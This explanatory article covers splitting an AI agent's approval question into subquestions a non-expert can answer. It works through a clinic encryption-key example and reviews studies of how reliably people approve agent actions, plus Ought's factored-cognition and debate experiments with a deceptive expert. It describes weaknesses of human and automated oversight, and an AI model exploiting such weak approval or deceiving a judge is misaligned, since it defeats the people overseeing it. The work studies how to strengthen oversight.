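# Breaking an AI agent's hard question into subquestions a non-expert can answer

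## What is being asked of the non-expert, and why split the question?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Most agents can also ask a person for approval before acting. This works only if the person can tell a good action from a bad one, and often no such person is available. One proposal for these cases is to break the agent's question into smaller questions that a non-expert can answer, and to build the decision from the answers. The proposal grew out of a research programme called factored cognition, which aims to split hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that whoever does one of them needs to know little about the whole.

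In an invented example used throughout, an AI agent runs the computers of a small medical clinic. Encryption scrambles the clinic's patient database so that only someone with the right keys (long secret numbers) can read it. One evening the agent finds a copy of the keys in a folder that a former contractor can still open. The only person available is the practice manager, who handles the rota, bills and suppliers and has never had to think about encryption. The agent asks the manager, "May I replace the encryption keys on the patient database tonight and delete the old ones?"

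Replacing keys is routine, but deleting the old ones can't be undone. If a backup still depends on an old key, deletion makes that backup permanently unreadable, and the clinic may not find out until it needs the backup. Doing nothing is also risky, because the exposed keys still work.

The root question is the one hard question the agent needs settled before it acts. The manager is the non-expert, the person who has to answer and could not judge the root question unaided. The manager is a non-expert only on this question. They know a good deal about the clinic that the agent does not, and some of it bears on the answer.

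Actions like this one are uncommon, so a slow procedure is practical when they do come up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models. Claude, one of those models, classified the actions and could not tell for certain which were real and which were simulated.

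### When an agent stops to ask

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) look for the policy that asks for help as rarely as possible while limiting how often the agent acts alone when help would have made the result materially better. They prove that the best policy is a threshold. The agent should ask when the probability that help would improve the result, given the situation and what the agent would do unaided, exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off depends on how many missed chances the agent's owner will tolerate.

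The agent's own doubt enters this rule only through v, and v depends on the helper as well. An agent can be thoroughly unsure about the keys and still gain nothing by asking a manager who can only guess. In these terms, splitting the question is an attempt to raise v without changing the person. (Where one person looks after several agents, the right moment to ask also depends on what else is waiting, as Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show.)

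Working agents do not yet follow the rule closely. An agent's own report of its confidence, the obvious stand-in for v, is a weak signal. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. Developers also directly train agents to ask. Anthropic does so with Claude, and reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude Code stops most often to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of its stops are requests for approval.

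An agent may also ask often without asking well. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks, removed or muddled several necessary facts in each, and gave the agent a tool for asking about them. With all the facts supplied, four models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out for themselves what to ask, they solved 4–24%. A language model played the human and supplied the missing fact whenever a question targeted it, so the drop occurred because the agents failed to ask the right questions.

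*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) provides the comparison most relevant to the clinic. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most of the scenarios form matched pairs that differ in a single feature. In one pair, the agent either moves a file to a Trash folder, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which the ten models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points.

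Pochampally then gave 48 of the scenarios to the same models as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often than it had chosen to ask when judging the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 47.5% to 4.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol, which changed least, went from 19.2% to 15.8%. The cause is unclear because several things differed at once, including that nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission in the live tasks. A written rule seems to help a good deal. On cases that an explicit policy settled, the three models Pochampally tested scored 97% or better. So a clinic could write "ask before deleting any key" and reasonably expect its agent to stop, but it is harder to make sure the agent then gets a useful answer.

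### How much a "yes" is worth

If the manager says yes, the agent certainly has permission. Whether it also has evidence that the action is safe depends on how the manager's answers vary with the facts. Bayes' rule puts it exactly:

odds of "safe" after a yes = odds of "safe" before × P(yes | safe) ÷ P(yes | unsafe)

A manager who cannot tell the two cases apart says yes equally often in both, so the ratio is 1 and the answer gives the agent no information about the backups.

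Real approvers can be close to that point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and the testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic was arguing for removing most such prompts, so the figure may well make the alternative look better than it is. Still, the testers had more relevant training than a practice manager has.

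Lay people did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which recruited 113 participants from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who ruled on every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of those unrequested actions were allowed more out of preference than error, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. But 12 of the 34 also let the agent read private messages. The prompts described everyday consequences in plain words, which may be why these participants did better than the testers, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

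That suggests explaining more, and explanation does help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the requests that broke a restriction. Adding the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. A screen that arranged the same facts around the action's overall consequence reduced it to 24.2%, although the difference between these two versions could be chance. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 92% to 86%.

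The studies are easier to compare when their results are expressed as ratios. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, and the final column also assumes a 10% initial chance that the agent's action was bad.

| Who answered | Yes to a good action | Yes to a bad action | Ratio | Chance it is bad after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, dangerous command (Anthropic) | at most 100% | 86% | at most 1.2 | at least 8.8% |
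| Volunteers, conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 55% | 1.7 | 6.3% |
| Lay people, everyday actions (Yan) | 94% | 40% | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| Volunteers, facts arranged by consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | 86% | 24% | 3.6 | 3.0% |

"Bad" means something different in each study, so the rows give only orders of magnitude. Even the best row leaves nearly a third of the original risk in place. The volunteers in the bottom row also had an advantage that the manager lacks, because what made a request wrong was on the screen in terms they could follow, and they only had to notice it. A full account of key management would give the manager the relevant facts without making the manager any better able to weigh them.

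The agent has alternatives to splitting the question. It could find an expert, and a clinic with a good support contract should probably do that, though this would mean a delay and a fee, and the expert will not know what is on the old drives in the storeroom. It could do nothing and leave the exposed keys in use. The clinic could also set rules in advance, but people seem reluctant to commit themselves. When Yan let 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for whole categories of action, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which returns the decision to them.

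Having a second AI system do the checking is a serious alternative. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers mostly approved, and the company has made it the default. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a change to the clinic's keys is a fair example. An automated check also can't supply facts that nobody has recorded or decide how much risk the clinic should bear.

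### What splitting changes

One reason to split the root question is that it combines several questions. Some are technical, and the agent can look up or test the answers. Others concern the clinic's habits or its tolerance for risk. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* similarly distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. If the manager answers the root question with a single "no", the agent can't tell whether the manager objects to the new keys, the deletion, or doing it tonight.

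Agents' questions are often mixed in this way. Pochampally took 227 cases where a model had ended a task with a question, and replied to each with the same plain go-ahead. In 120 of them the model had only asked for permission, and it then acted 97.5% of the time. The other 107 questions needed more than a yes, because they offered alternatives, asked about timing, or combined permission with a request for information. Models acted on 65% of the questions about alternatives, 33% of those about timing, and 75% of the mixed ones.

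A subquestion is a smaller question whose answer helps to answer a larger one. For example, "Does the clinic ever restore anything from the old backup drive?" is a subquestion the manager might answer from memory. If the manager answers it without splitting it further, it is a leaf question. The root question and all the subquestions beneath it form a question tree, whose depth is the number of levels below the root. Decomposition splits a question into subquestions, and recomposition combines their answers into an answer to the larger question. The context of a subquestion is everything the answerer sees or knows when answering it. A subquestion is self-contained if someone could answer it without knowing the root question. The one about the backup drive is self-contained because a stranger with access to the clinic's records could answer it.

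In the clinic, the agent already has a plan, and the manager's job is to check it. Splitting up the checking of an existing answer is called factored evaluation, and it is a narrower task than producing the plan piece by piece.

These ideas come from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed training powerful systems on judgments that a person reaches with the help of many AI assistants, each working on part of the problem. Ought, a research organisation founded by the former Stanford researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied whether thinking can be divided this way. It began with a $525,000 grant from the funder Open Philanthropy in May 2018 and a further grant from Christiano himself. *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists Christiano's enthusiasm among the reasons for Open Philanthropy's grant.

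Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, perhaps about a field of physics they have never heard of. They then get 100 assistants, who are fast copies of themselves with 15 minutes each, and every assistant gets 100 more. No copy starts out knowing more physics than the original, so anything the group can do that one person can't must come from how they divide the work. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, and Ought's *AMA* describes Elicit's design as an implementation of factored cognition.

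### Help with one decision, and help with training

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses decomposition to train models, which is a different purpose from helping a clinic make a decision tonight. A person receives a question, asks the current model a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then answers the original question. The model learns to predict the answers that the person reaches with help from its copies, and the improved model assists in the next round. After training, the model answers in one step, without the decomposition, by whatever method it has learned.

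The experiments by Christiano and colleagues needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, which a hand-written program supplied instead of a person. The tasks were small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The researchers say explicitly that the results do not show whether people can decompose real problems.

Decision-time help is human judgment that an agent seeks on a particular action before taking it. The clinic has one root question, one manager and a deadline. In training, a model learns from thousands of answers together, so scattered careless ones do limited harm as long as they don't all lean the same way. The clinic doesn't have thousands of answers to average out mistakes, so one wrong answer about the backup drive may decide the root question. Ensembling, which means giving the same subquestion to several people and combining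 their answers, is hard with only one manager in the building.

However, the manager and the agent can examine the real situation, while someone who labels examples for training usually has only a description. The manager can walk to the storeroom and look, or call the colleague who set up the backups, and the agent can try opening an old backup to see which key it needs. Their answers have to settle only one action at one clinic, and "wait until morning" is an acceptable result.

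## How is one question split, answered and put back together?

Researchers have studied a five-step procedure that is stricter than a conversation between the agent and the manager, so that anyone can later see which answer led to which conclusion. The agent, a second AI model or a person can take most of the roles.

1. Decompose the root question by writing subquestions whose answers would together settle it. The agent usually does this because it knows the plan, but a second model could do it, or a specialist could write a checklist in advance.
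2. Decide which subquestions to split again. If somebody can answer a subquestion reliably in the time available, it becomes a leaf question. Otherwise it goes back to step 1. The agent can make this choice, or the person who receives a subquestion can return it as too hard.
3. Answer the leaf questions. The agent takes those it can look up or test, and the manager takes those that need a person. A second model can check the agent's answers.
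4. Recompose, working upwards from the leaves. A person or a model can weigh the answers, or a written rule can combine them mechanically ("yes only if all three are yes").
5. Stop when the root question has an answer or the time runs out. If the answers leave the matter open and time remains, write new subquestions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a current method for splitting questions, called iterative subtask delegation. The model states the objective, divides the task and answers each part several times. If most of its answers to a part agree, it suggests that answer, which the person can edit. The person fills in the other parts. The model then either splits whatever is still unresolved or combines the answers into a final response for the person to review.

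A simpler version has only one round. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question, answer every part and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People answered the parts where the model's confidence was below 0.8 and could overrule it on the others. The model then combined all the answers in a single step.

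In both versions, the model's confidence determines which questions the person has to think about. At the clinic, the agent might be 95% confident that nobody uses the patient database after 9 p.m., because the logs show that no one has for months. But the manager knows that tonight's vaccination session runs until 10. The agent will learn this only if the manager reads the suggested answer carefully, which they have little reason to do when the confidence score is high.

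### Choosing the questions and deciding what to reveal

The agent can write all its subquestions at the start, or choose each one after getting the previous answer. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes both approaches for language models. In least-to-most prompting, the model first lists the subquestions and then answers them in order, with access to the earlier answers. In another method, a separately trained component writes each new subquestion from the original question and the knowledge gathered so far, until it meets a stopping condition.

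A fixed list of subquestions suits a familiar process. According to *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of such methods, a list written by people makes results more consistent and can include checks for mistakes models tend to make. The clinic's IT supplier could write one for key changes, but it would cover a missing backup drive only if the supplier had thought of that. An agent that chooses subquestions as it goes can follow up on a surprise, but the manager can't tell how many more are coming, and nobody can review the whole set beforehand.

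In the *Recursive Language Models* (2025) experiments, models split long tasks and passed the parts to further model calls. They often corrected a poor first split with later ones, but the quality of the first split still affected the final result. Worked examples of splitting improved both the first split and the final result, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

Another choice is whether the person answering a subquestion may see the root question. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), each participant saw only one step of an argument about a film review and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Xu and colleagues instead showed people the full decomposition. Shi and colleagues had the model explain why each part mattered.

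Hiding the root question stops people from biasing their answers towards the result they want. A manager who wants to go home may check the backup drives less carefully if they know a problem there will keep them late. But someone who can't see the root question can't point out that a subquestion doesn't help answer it. The clinic's manager has already heard the root question, so the agent can only try to write subquestions that don't depend on it.

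### Producing an answer or checking one

Ought's early experiments divided the work of producing an answer, which Ought called factored generation. In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation. Its *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with a trivial task. In the generation version, a participant lists the nouns in a sentence. In the evaluation version, the participant says whether "dog" or "cat" better answers the question of what the nouns are.

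Ought had several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or models can already give good answers, nobody needs to reproduce their skill by combining many small steps. Factored generation had also required extremely large trees of subquestions for any task of interest.

Evaluation can be recursive too. In Ought's 2019 experiments, a judge who could not read the full text chose between two answers about it, one from an honest expert and one from an expert trying to deceive. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question received two more competing answers, and a different judge chose between them. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking further questions.

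In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller described how this might help someone choose between laser eye surgery and glasses. One adviser says the risks of surgery outweigh the benefits, and another says it will pay for itself within ten years. Someone without medical knowledge can't tell which answer is better, but they can read the most recent clinical trial and check whether a summary of the factors it mentions is accurate. They can then use several such answers to judge answers to somewhat larger questions, and eventually to decide which option suits them better on the factors they care about.

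If the clinic's plan fails the manager's check, the agent has to produce a better one and submit it. Ought expected practical systems to combine generation and evaluation.

### A person who can consult copies of themselves

The thought experiment about a person with 15 minutes and a supply of fast copies has an exact form:

A₀(Q) = the person's answer to question Q after 15 minutes alone

Aₙ₊₁(Q) = the person's answer to Q after 15 minutes, when Aₙ answers any subquestions they ask

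A₁ is a person with ordinary assistants, A₂ is a person whose assistants have assistants, and so on. Christiano named the version with no limit on the levels HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers every subquestion exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. He proposed it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgment, but left open how capable a practical approximation could be.

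A real system needs a limit, and Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* suggests a budget of calls. Whoever holds a question assigns part of the budget to each subquestion and gets back any unused calls. When the budget runs out, they have to answer with the information they have.

Without a tight budget, the number of questions grows quickly. If each question splits into b subquestions and the tree has depth d, there are b^d leaf questions. With 100 assistants per person, a tree of depth 2 has 10,000 leaves, which take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. At depth 3, there are a million leaves, which take 250,000 hours. The imaginary copies return answers instantly, but the clinic's manager answers one question at a time. With three subquestions per question and a minute for each leaf, the manager would need 9 minutes at depth 2, 81 minutes at depth 4, and a little over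 12 hours at depth 6.

Ought ran into this problem even after it switched to evaluation. One extreme tree involved 42 subquestions, 22 participants and 195 assignments, and after more than two months its root question still had no answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path and conceded the rest of the tree to each other. That leaves roughly one question to examine at each level, but the result depends on choosing the right path.

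In iterated amplification, a training method from Christiano and colleagues, a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. Each round uses only one level of decomposition, so the method never builds the large tree. If all goes well, the model still ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person. The help in any one round can be slight, because the model would still have something to learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

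Both HCH and iterated amplification rely on some form of the factored cognition hypothesis. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) loosely state it as the idea that people can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly dividing them into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original. They added a time limit for their experiment, in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in a relay. Each programmer had ten minutes, including reading time, before handing the notes and code to someone new.

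Without the time limit, the hypothesis would be nearly empty, because "study cryptography for three years, then answer" would count as a subtask. Someone with ten minutes can't learn a field, so any understanding the answer requires has to come from what people already know, from how somebody divided the question, or from written answers to other parts. Researchers disagree about whether every hard question can be answered this way.

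The clinic has an advantage over HCH because its manager and agent know different things, so each part of the question can go to whoever can answer it. The parts can therefore be quite different from the original question. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), which trains models to delegate to copies of themselves, mostly uses tasks whose parts resemble smaller versions of the original, but acknowledges that many real tasks divide differently. The clinic's task does too, since "Where are the backup drives?" is part of a question about encryption but not a smaller version of it.

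### The clinic's question as a tree

The agent might divide its question about the keys into three subquestions and eight leaf questions. The answers in the last column are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Subquestion | Leaf question | Kind of leaf | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Can the agent safely install new keys tonight? | A1. When will people stop using the patient database this evening? | The manager knows | At ten, after the vaccination session |
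| | A2. The agent rehearsed the change on a copy of the database and reversed it. Does that show it could reverse the real change? | Technical | Yes, as long as the old keys still exist |
| | A3. If the work overruns, may the clinic open an hour late tomorrow? | The manager decides | Yes |
| B. Would the clinic lose anything it needs if the old keys were gone? | B1. Where does the clinic keep backups that the agent can't reach? | The manager knows | On two drives in the storeroom |
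| | B2. With the old keys switched off on the office computer, open a file from each drive. Does a patient's record appear, or an error? | The manager can check | First drive: an error. Second drive: missing |
| | B3. Does anything else depend on the old keys? | Technical | The agent's search of the network found nothing |
| C. Can the deletion wait? | C1. Is there a locked place, away from the computers, for a copy of the old keys? | The manager knows | Yes, the office safe |
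| | C2. Would the clinic rather keep the old keys for a month, with a small risk of theft, or delete them now, with a small risk of losing old records? | The manager decides | Keep them |

The manager can answer A1, B1 and C1 from memory, and B2 by following an instruction. They can tell a patient's record from an error message without understanding encryption, but they have to trust that the test measures the right thing. The test needs a second step only if the first attempt gives an error, which could mean either that the drive requires the old keys or that it is damaged. The manager gets an error, so the agent asks them to switch the old keys back on and try again, and this time a record appears.

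Only the manager can decide A3 and C2, assuming the clinic's owners have given them the authority. C2 is not self-contained, because nobody can weigh a risk of theft against a risk of losing records without knowing what the records are worth to the clinic. Christiano and colleagues expected such judgments even in technical planning. In their example, a person compares two designs for a public transit system. The person can use the answers to subquestions about cost, usefulness and possible problems, but still has to decide how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept.

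A2 and B3 still need expertise after the split. The agent can report that its rehearsal worked, but somebody has to judge how much a rehearsal proves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same difficulty in AI safety research, where a subtask might be to judge how far one experiment bears on whether a different AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about such a subtask, but most existing methods assume that one person can settle it. Splitting is still useful if the remaining judgments are easier than the original question. The manager's guess about A2 would be no more reliable than their guess about the root question, so the agent should ask a second model or the IT supplier about A2. Either can assess one narrow question faster than the whole plan.

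### From eight answers to one decision

The agent should write down how it will combine the answers before it hears them. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) applies a similar principle in training. A model that delegates a subtask first fixes a short list of weighted criteria for success, so that it can't adjust them to suit the result. For the clinic, two rules would do:

- Install the new keys tonight if the database is free (A1), the agent can reverse the change (A2) and the manager accepts a possible delay (A3).
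- Delete the old keys tonight only if every backup opens without them (B1 and B2), nothing else depends on them (B3), and the agent no longer needs them to reverse the change (A2).

Branch C matters only if the second rule doesn't allow the deletion. The manager should see both rules, because choosing the conditions already means deciding how much risk the clinic will bear.

Both are weakest-link rules, in which one failed condition is enough for a "no". Ought used such a rule for its arguments about film reviews, accepting a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. To check the step from the parts to the whole, it also had people assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was. The agent could similarly ask a second model, "If all these answers are correct, could deleting the keys still do harm?" That might reveal a condition the agent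 forgot to include.

With the answers in the table, the first rule gives "yes" and the second gives "no". The agent installs the new keys after ten, the old ones go into the safe, and the deletion is postponed. A plain "no" to the root question would have blocked the new keys as well. Postponing the deletion adds little security risk. Once the database uses the new keys, anyone who copied the old ones can open only old copies of the data, and deleting the clinic's set wouldn't prevent that.

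Nobody can answer B2 for the second drive tonight. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the program that decomposed the questions returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Under a weakest-link rule, one question mark makes the whole result a question mark unless another condition has failed. At the clinic, the result for the first drive has already ruled out deletion, so the missing drive doesn't affect tonight's decision. If the first drive had opened without the old keys, the missing drive alone could have been enough to rule out deletion, because an agent should treat "unknown" as "no" when it can't undo the action.

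The unknown answer can be updated later. Ought's taxonomy describes trees in which questions stay open to revision, and changing an answer marks everything that relied on it as out of date. If the second drive turns up on Thursday, the agent can repeat B2 for that drive and then revisit only the questions above B2.

An unknown answer to A2 would be harder to handle. The agent could not be sure of reversing the change, but leaving the exposed keys in use is risky too, so "no" is no longer a safe default. The agent would have to ask the manager whether the clinic would rather risk another night with the exposed keys or a change that might leave the database unusable in the morning. To answer sensibly, the manager would need a rough idea of how likely each outcome is, which is another technical question.

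## What happened when people worked on pieces without seeing the whole?

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran a series of experiments in which people worked on parts of a problem without understanding the whole. One experiment limited their time, another how much text they could read, and another how many steps of an argument they could see. People did all the work without AI models. One person with an hour or two, or with the full text, could usually have solved the problem alone, so the researchers could tell whether a group had got it right.

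### Programming in ten-minute turns

The programming relay ran from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber, who led it, took the problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to a new player. The chain ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

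Players could read the whole puzzle. But few had time to understand a hard one, catch up on the notes and add something, so most needed an earlier player to have set up a small job for them.

Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 programmers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. They thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay took 12 hours of work per solved puzzle, but that figure includes many hours spent on puzzles that people stopped working on. In an interim report, Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, about seven per puzzle, and 15 of the 40 puzzles had fewer than five. One person working alone for 40 minutes would also have left many of those 15 unsolved. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

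In the longest chain, forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about numbers whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, and never solved it. Their program kept a row of true-or-false marks for the digits a number had used, and one line of code wrongly set the mark for the first digit to false. The error was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure, because such a mistake is hard to find in ten minutes in a program of that size.

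The clinic's manager could be in a similar position. Suppose the agent's instructions for testing the backup drives switched off the wrong key. The manager would carry out the test as instructed and see a patient's record, but the screen wouldn't show the error.

The notes were sometimes a burden. One player later recalled ten-page documents with no clear next step, and a few turns spent entirely on reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a specific task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a competent programmer can do without seeing the puzzle. Ought found it helpful when players left tests for the finished parts and a simpler restatement of the problem. But people tended to need several attempts before they stopped trying to solve as much as possible themselves, and on average they had fewer than three turns. Some couldn't have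 solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so it is hard to say how many of the failures came from splitting up the work.

Programmers can do better with small pieces when somebody designs the pieces beforehand. In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues, 2019), nine programmers built a small web service for to-do lists. A client first described which requests the service should accept and how it should respond, and software turned the description into tasks. In each task, a programmer saw one function with its description and tests, added one behaviour, and immediately ran the code to check it. The group completed 350 tasks, typically in under five minutes each, and correctly implemented 27 of the 34 required behaviours.

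Building a to-do list program takes much less insight than solving a Project Euler puzzle, and Aghayi and colleagues had no comparison group, so their success doesn't show that hard thinking can be split. It does suggest that a running program greatly helps someone who can't see the whole, by exposing some mistakes immediately. The clinic's manager gets a little of the same help when opening a file from a backup drive, but none when judging how much the agent's rehearsal proves.

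### From answering questions to judging answers

While the relay was running, Ought also tried proper question trees. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Software showed each participant one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, to answer or split further. Questions that take one reader five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, and they finished only a few of those they attempted.

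Ought thought the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, which made the problems needlessly hard, and it came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write. To save time, it introduced "oracles", people with the full text who directly answered the subquestions least useful for testing whether splitting works.

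The oracles brought the experiments close to factored evaluation. Once somebody can fill in the easy branches, the remaining task is to find the branch where splitting breaks down, and an opponent who wins by finding one is well suited to look for it. That contest is much like a judge choosing between two rival answers. Besides the huge trees and the relative ease of checking, Ought had a reason for factored evaluation that concerned training. When a model imitates people's answers imperfectly, the people training it need some measure of which imperfections matter, and a judge who picks the better of two answers provides one. The clinic has no model to train, but it does have a finished plan to check.

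### One honest expert and one deceiver

In the 2019 experiments with an honest and a deceptive expert, the root question was what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge had six questions and could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, so never saw the whole review. The honest expert was supposed to be accurate and helpful. According to Stuhlmüller's description of the instructions, the deceptive expert won by getting the judge to accept a plausible answer that would be clearly wrong to anyone with the full text.

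Ought ensured that nobody could lie about a quotation or where it appeared in the text, so judges could always rely on the reviewer's own words.

Stuhlmüller gave an example from a similar experiment with a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. One expert said fundamental problems doomed the plan, and the other said it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. A judge who knows nothing about the project can't choose between these answers. Further down the tree, one argument was that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a small boat from the material. A judge could then ask whether the presenters thought it would work at full scale. Given two quotations, one of them about the presenters' doubts, the judge could choose the relevant one without knowing anything about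 shipbuilding.

In the record-review experiments, Ought could not show that judges reliably chose the honest answer. The work was also slow, though the tree of 42 subquestions that had no answer after two months was an extreme case. Its 195 assignments come to about three a day, so much of the delay may have been spent waiting for one of the 22 participants to take the next turn.

Ought had treated the experiment as a game, hoping that people trying to win would discover good questions to ask. They mostly discovered tricks specific to the game's rules and to Pitchfork reviews. A more general proposal was to have experts state how likely each answer was to be right and which parts of it might mislead. Paul Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested always asking the experts which procedure the judge should use to decide. None of the strategies seemed sufficient alone,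 and Ought concluded that a few people needed to focus fully on them.

Careless mistakes were a separate problem. Even a skilled judge sometimes misread a question or passage, and one mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought therefore decided to try ensembling.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

The next experiment, published in January 2020, addressed several of these difficulties. It used one of the strategies proposed in 2019, giving judges an argument that an expert had already written out in full instead of having them ask questions as they went. Every tree was therefore complete from the start, and many people could judge the same step.

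Ought randomly picked reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert, one of Ought's employees, read a review and wrote a root claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A different expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge was supposed to see only one step, either from the quotations to a subclaim or from the subclaims to the root claim, and estimated how likely that step was to hold.

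Each tree had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it, and at depth 2, the expert added subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed the 49 trees that had at least four judgments on every step. Depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps, with seven or eight judgments per step.

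To turn so many judgments into a verdict, the researchers needed two numbers, a percentile p and a threshold t:

a step passes if the p-th percentile of its judgments is above t

a claim passes if every one of its steps passes

For example, the 25th percentile of the judgments 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. Requiring every step to pass is the weakest-link rule from the clinic example.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

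| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 0, judges saw only the claim and could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of 51. Yet a percentile and threshold chosen after the fact still produced an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. Precision was perfect, but only two claims were accepted. Some of the apparent success at depths 1 and 2 must come from the same freedom to choose the percentile and threshold afterward.

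The figures also don't establish that subclaims helped. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1, but some of them had more text to read, up to 600 characters instead of 400. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths really differ.

### One sceptic among seven

Other choices of percentile and threshold give much worse results. The table below applies four of them to the depth-2 trees. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The ratio is the chance of a yes to a true claim divided by the chance of a yes to a false one, the same ratio used earlier for people approving an agent's actions.

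| A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False claims accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile is above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 4% | 10 |
| 1st percentile is above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 4% | 9 |
| 25th percentile is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 32% | 1.6 |
| 50th percentile is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 16% | 1.6 |

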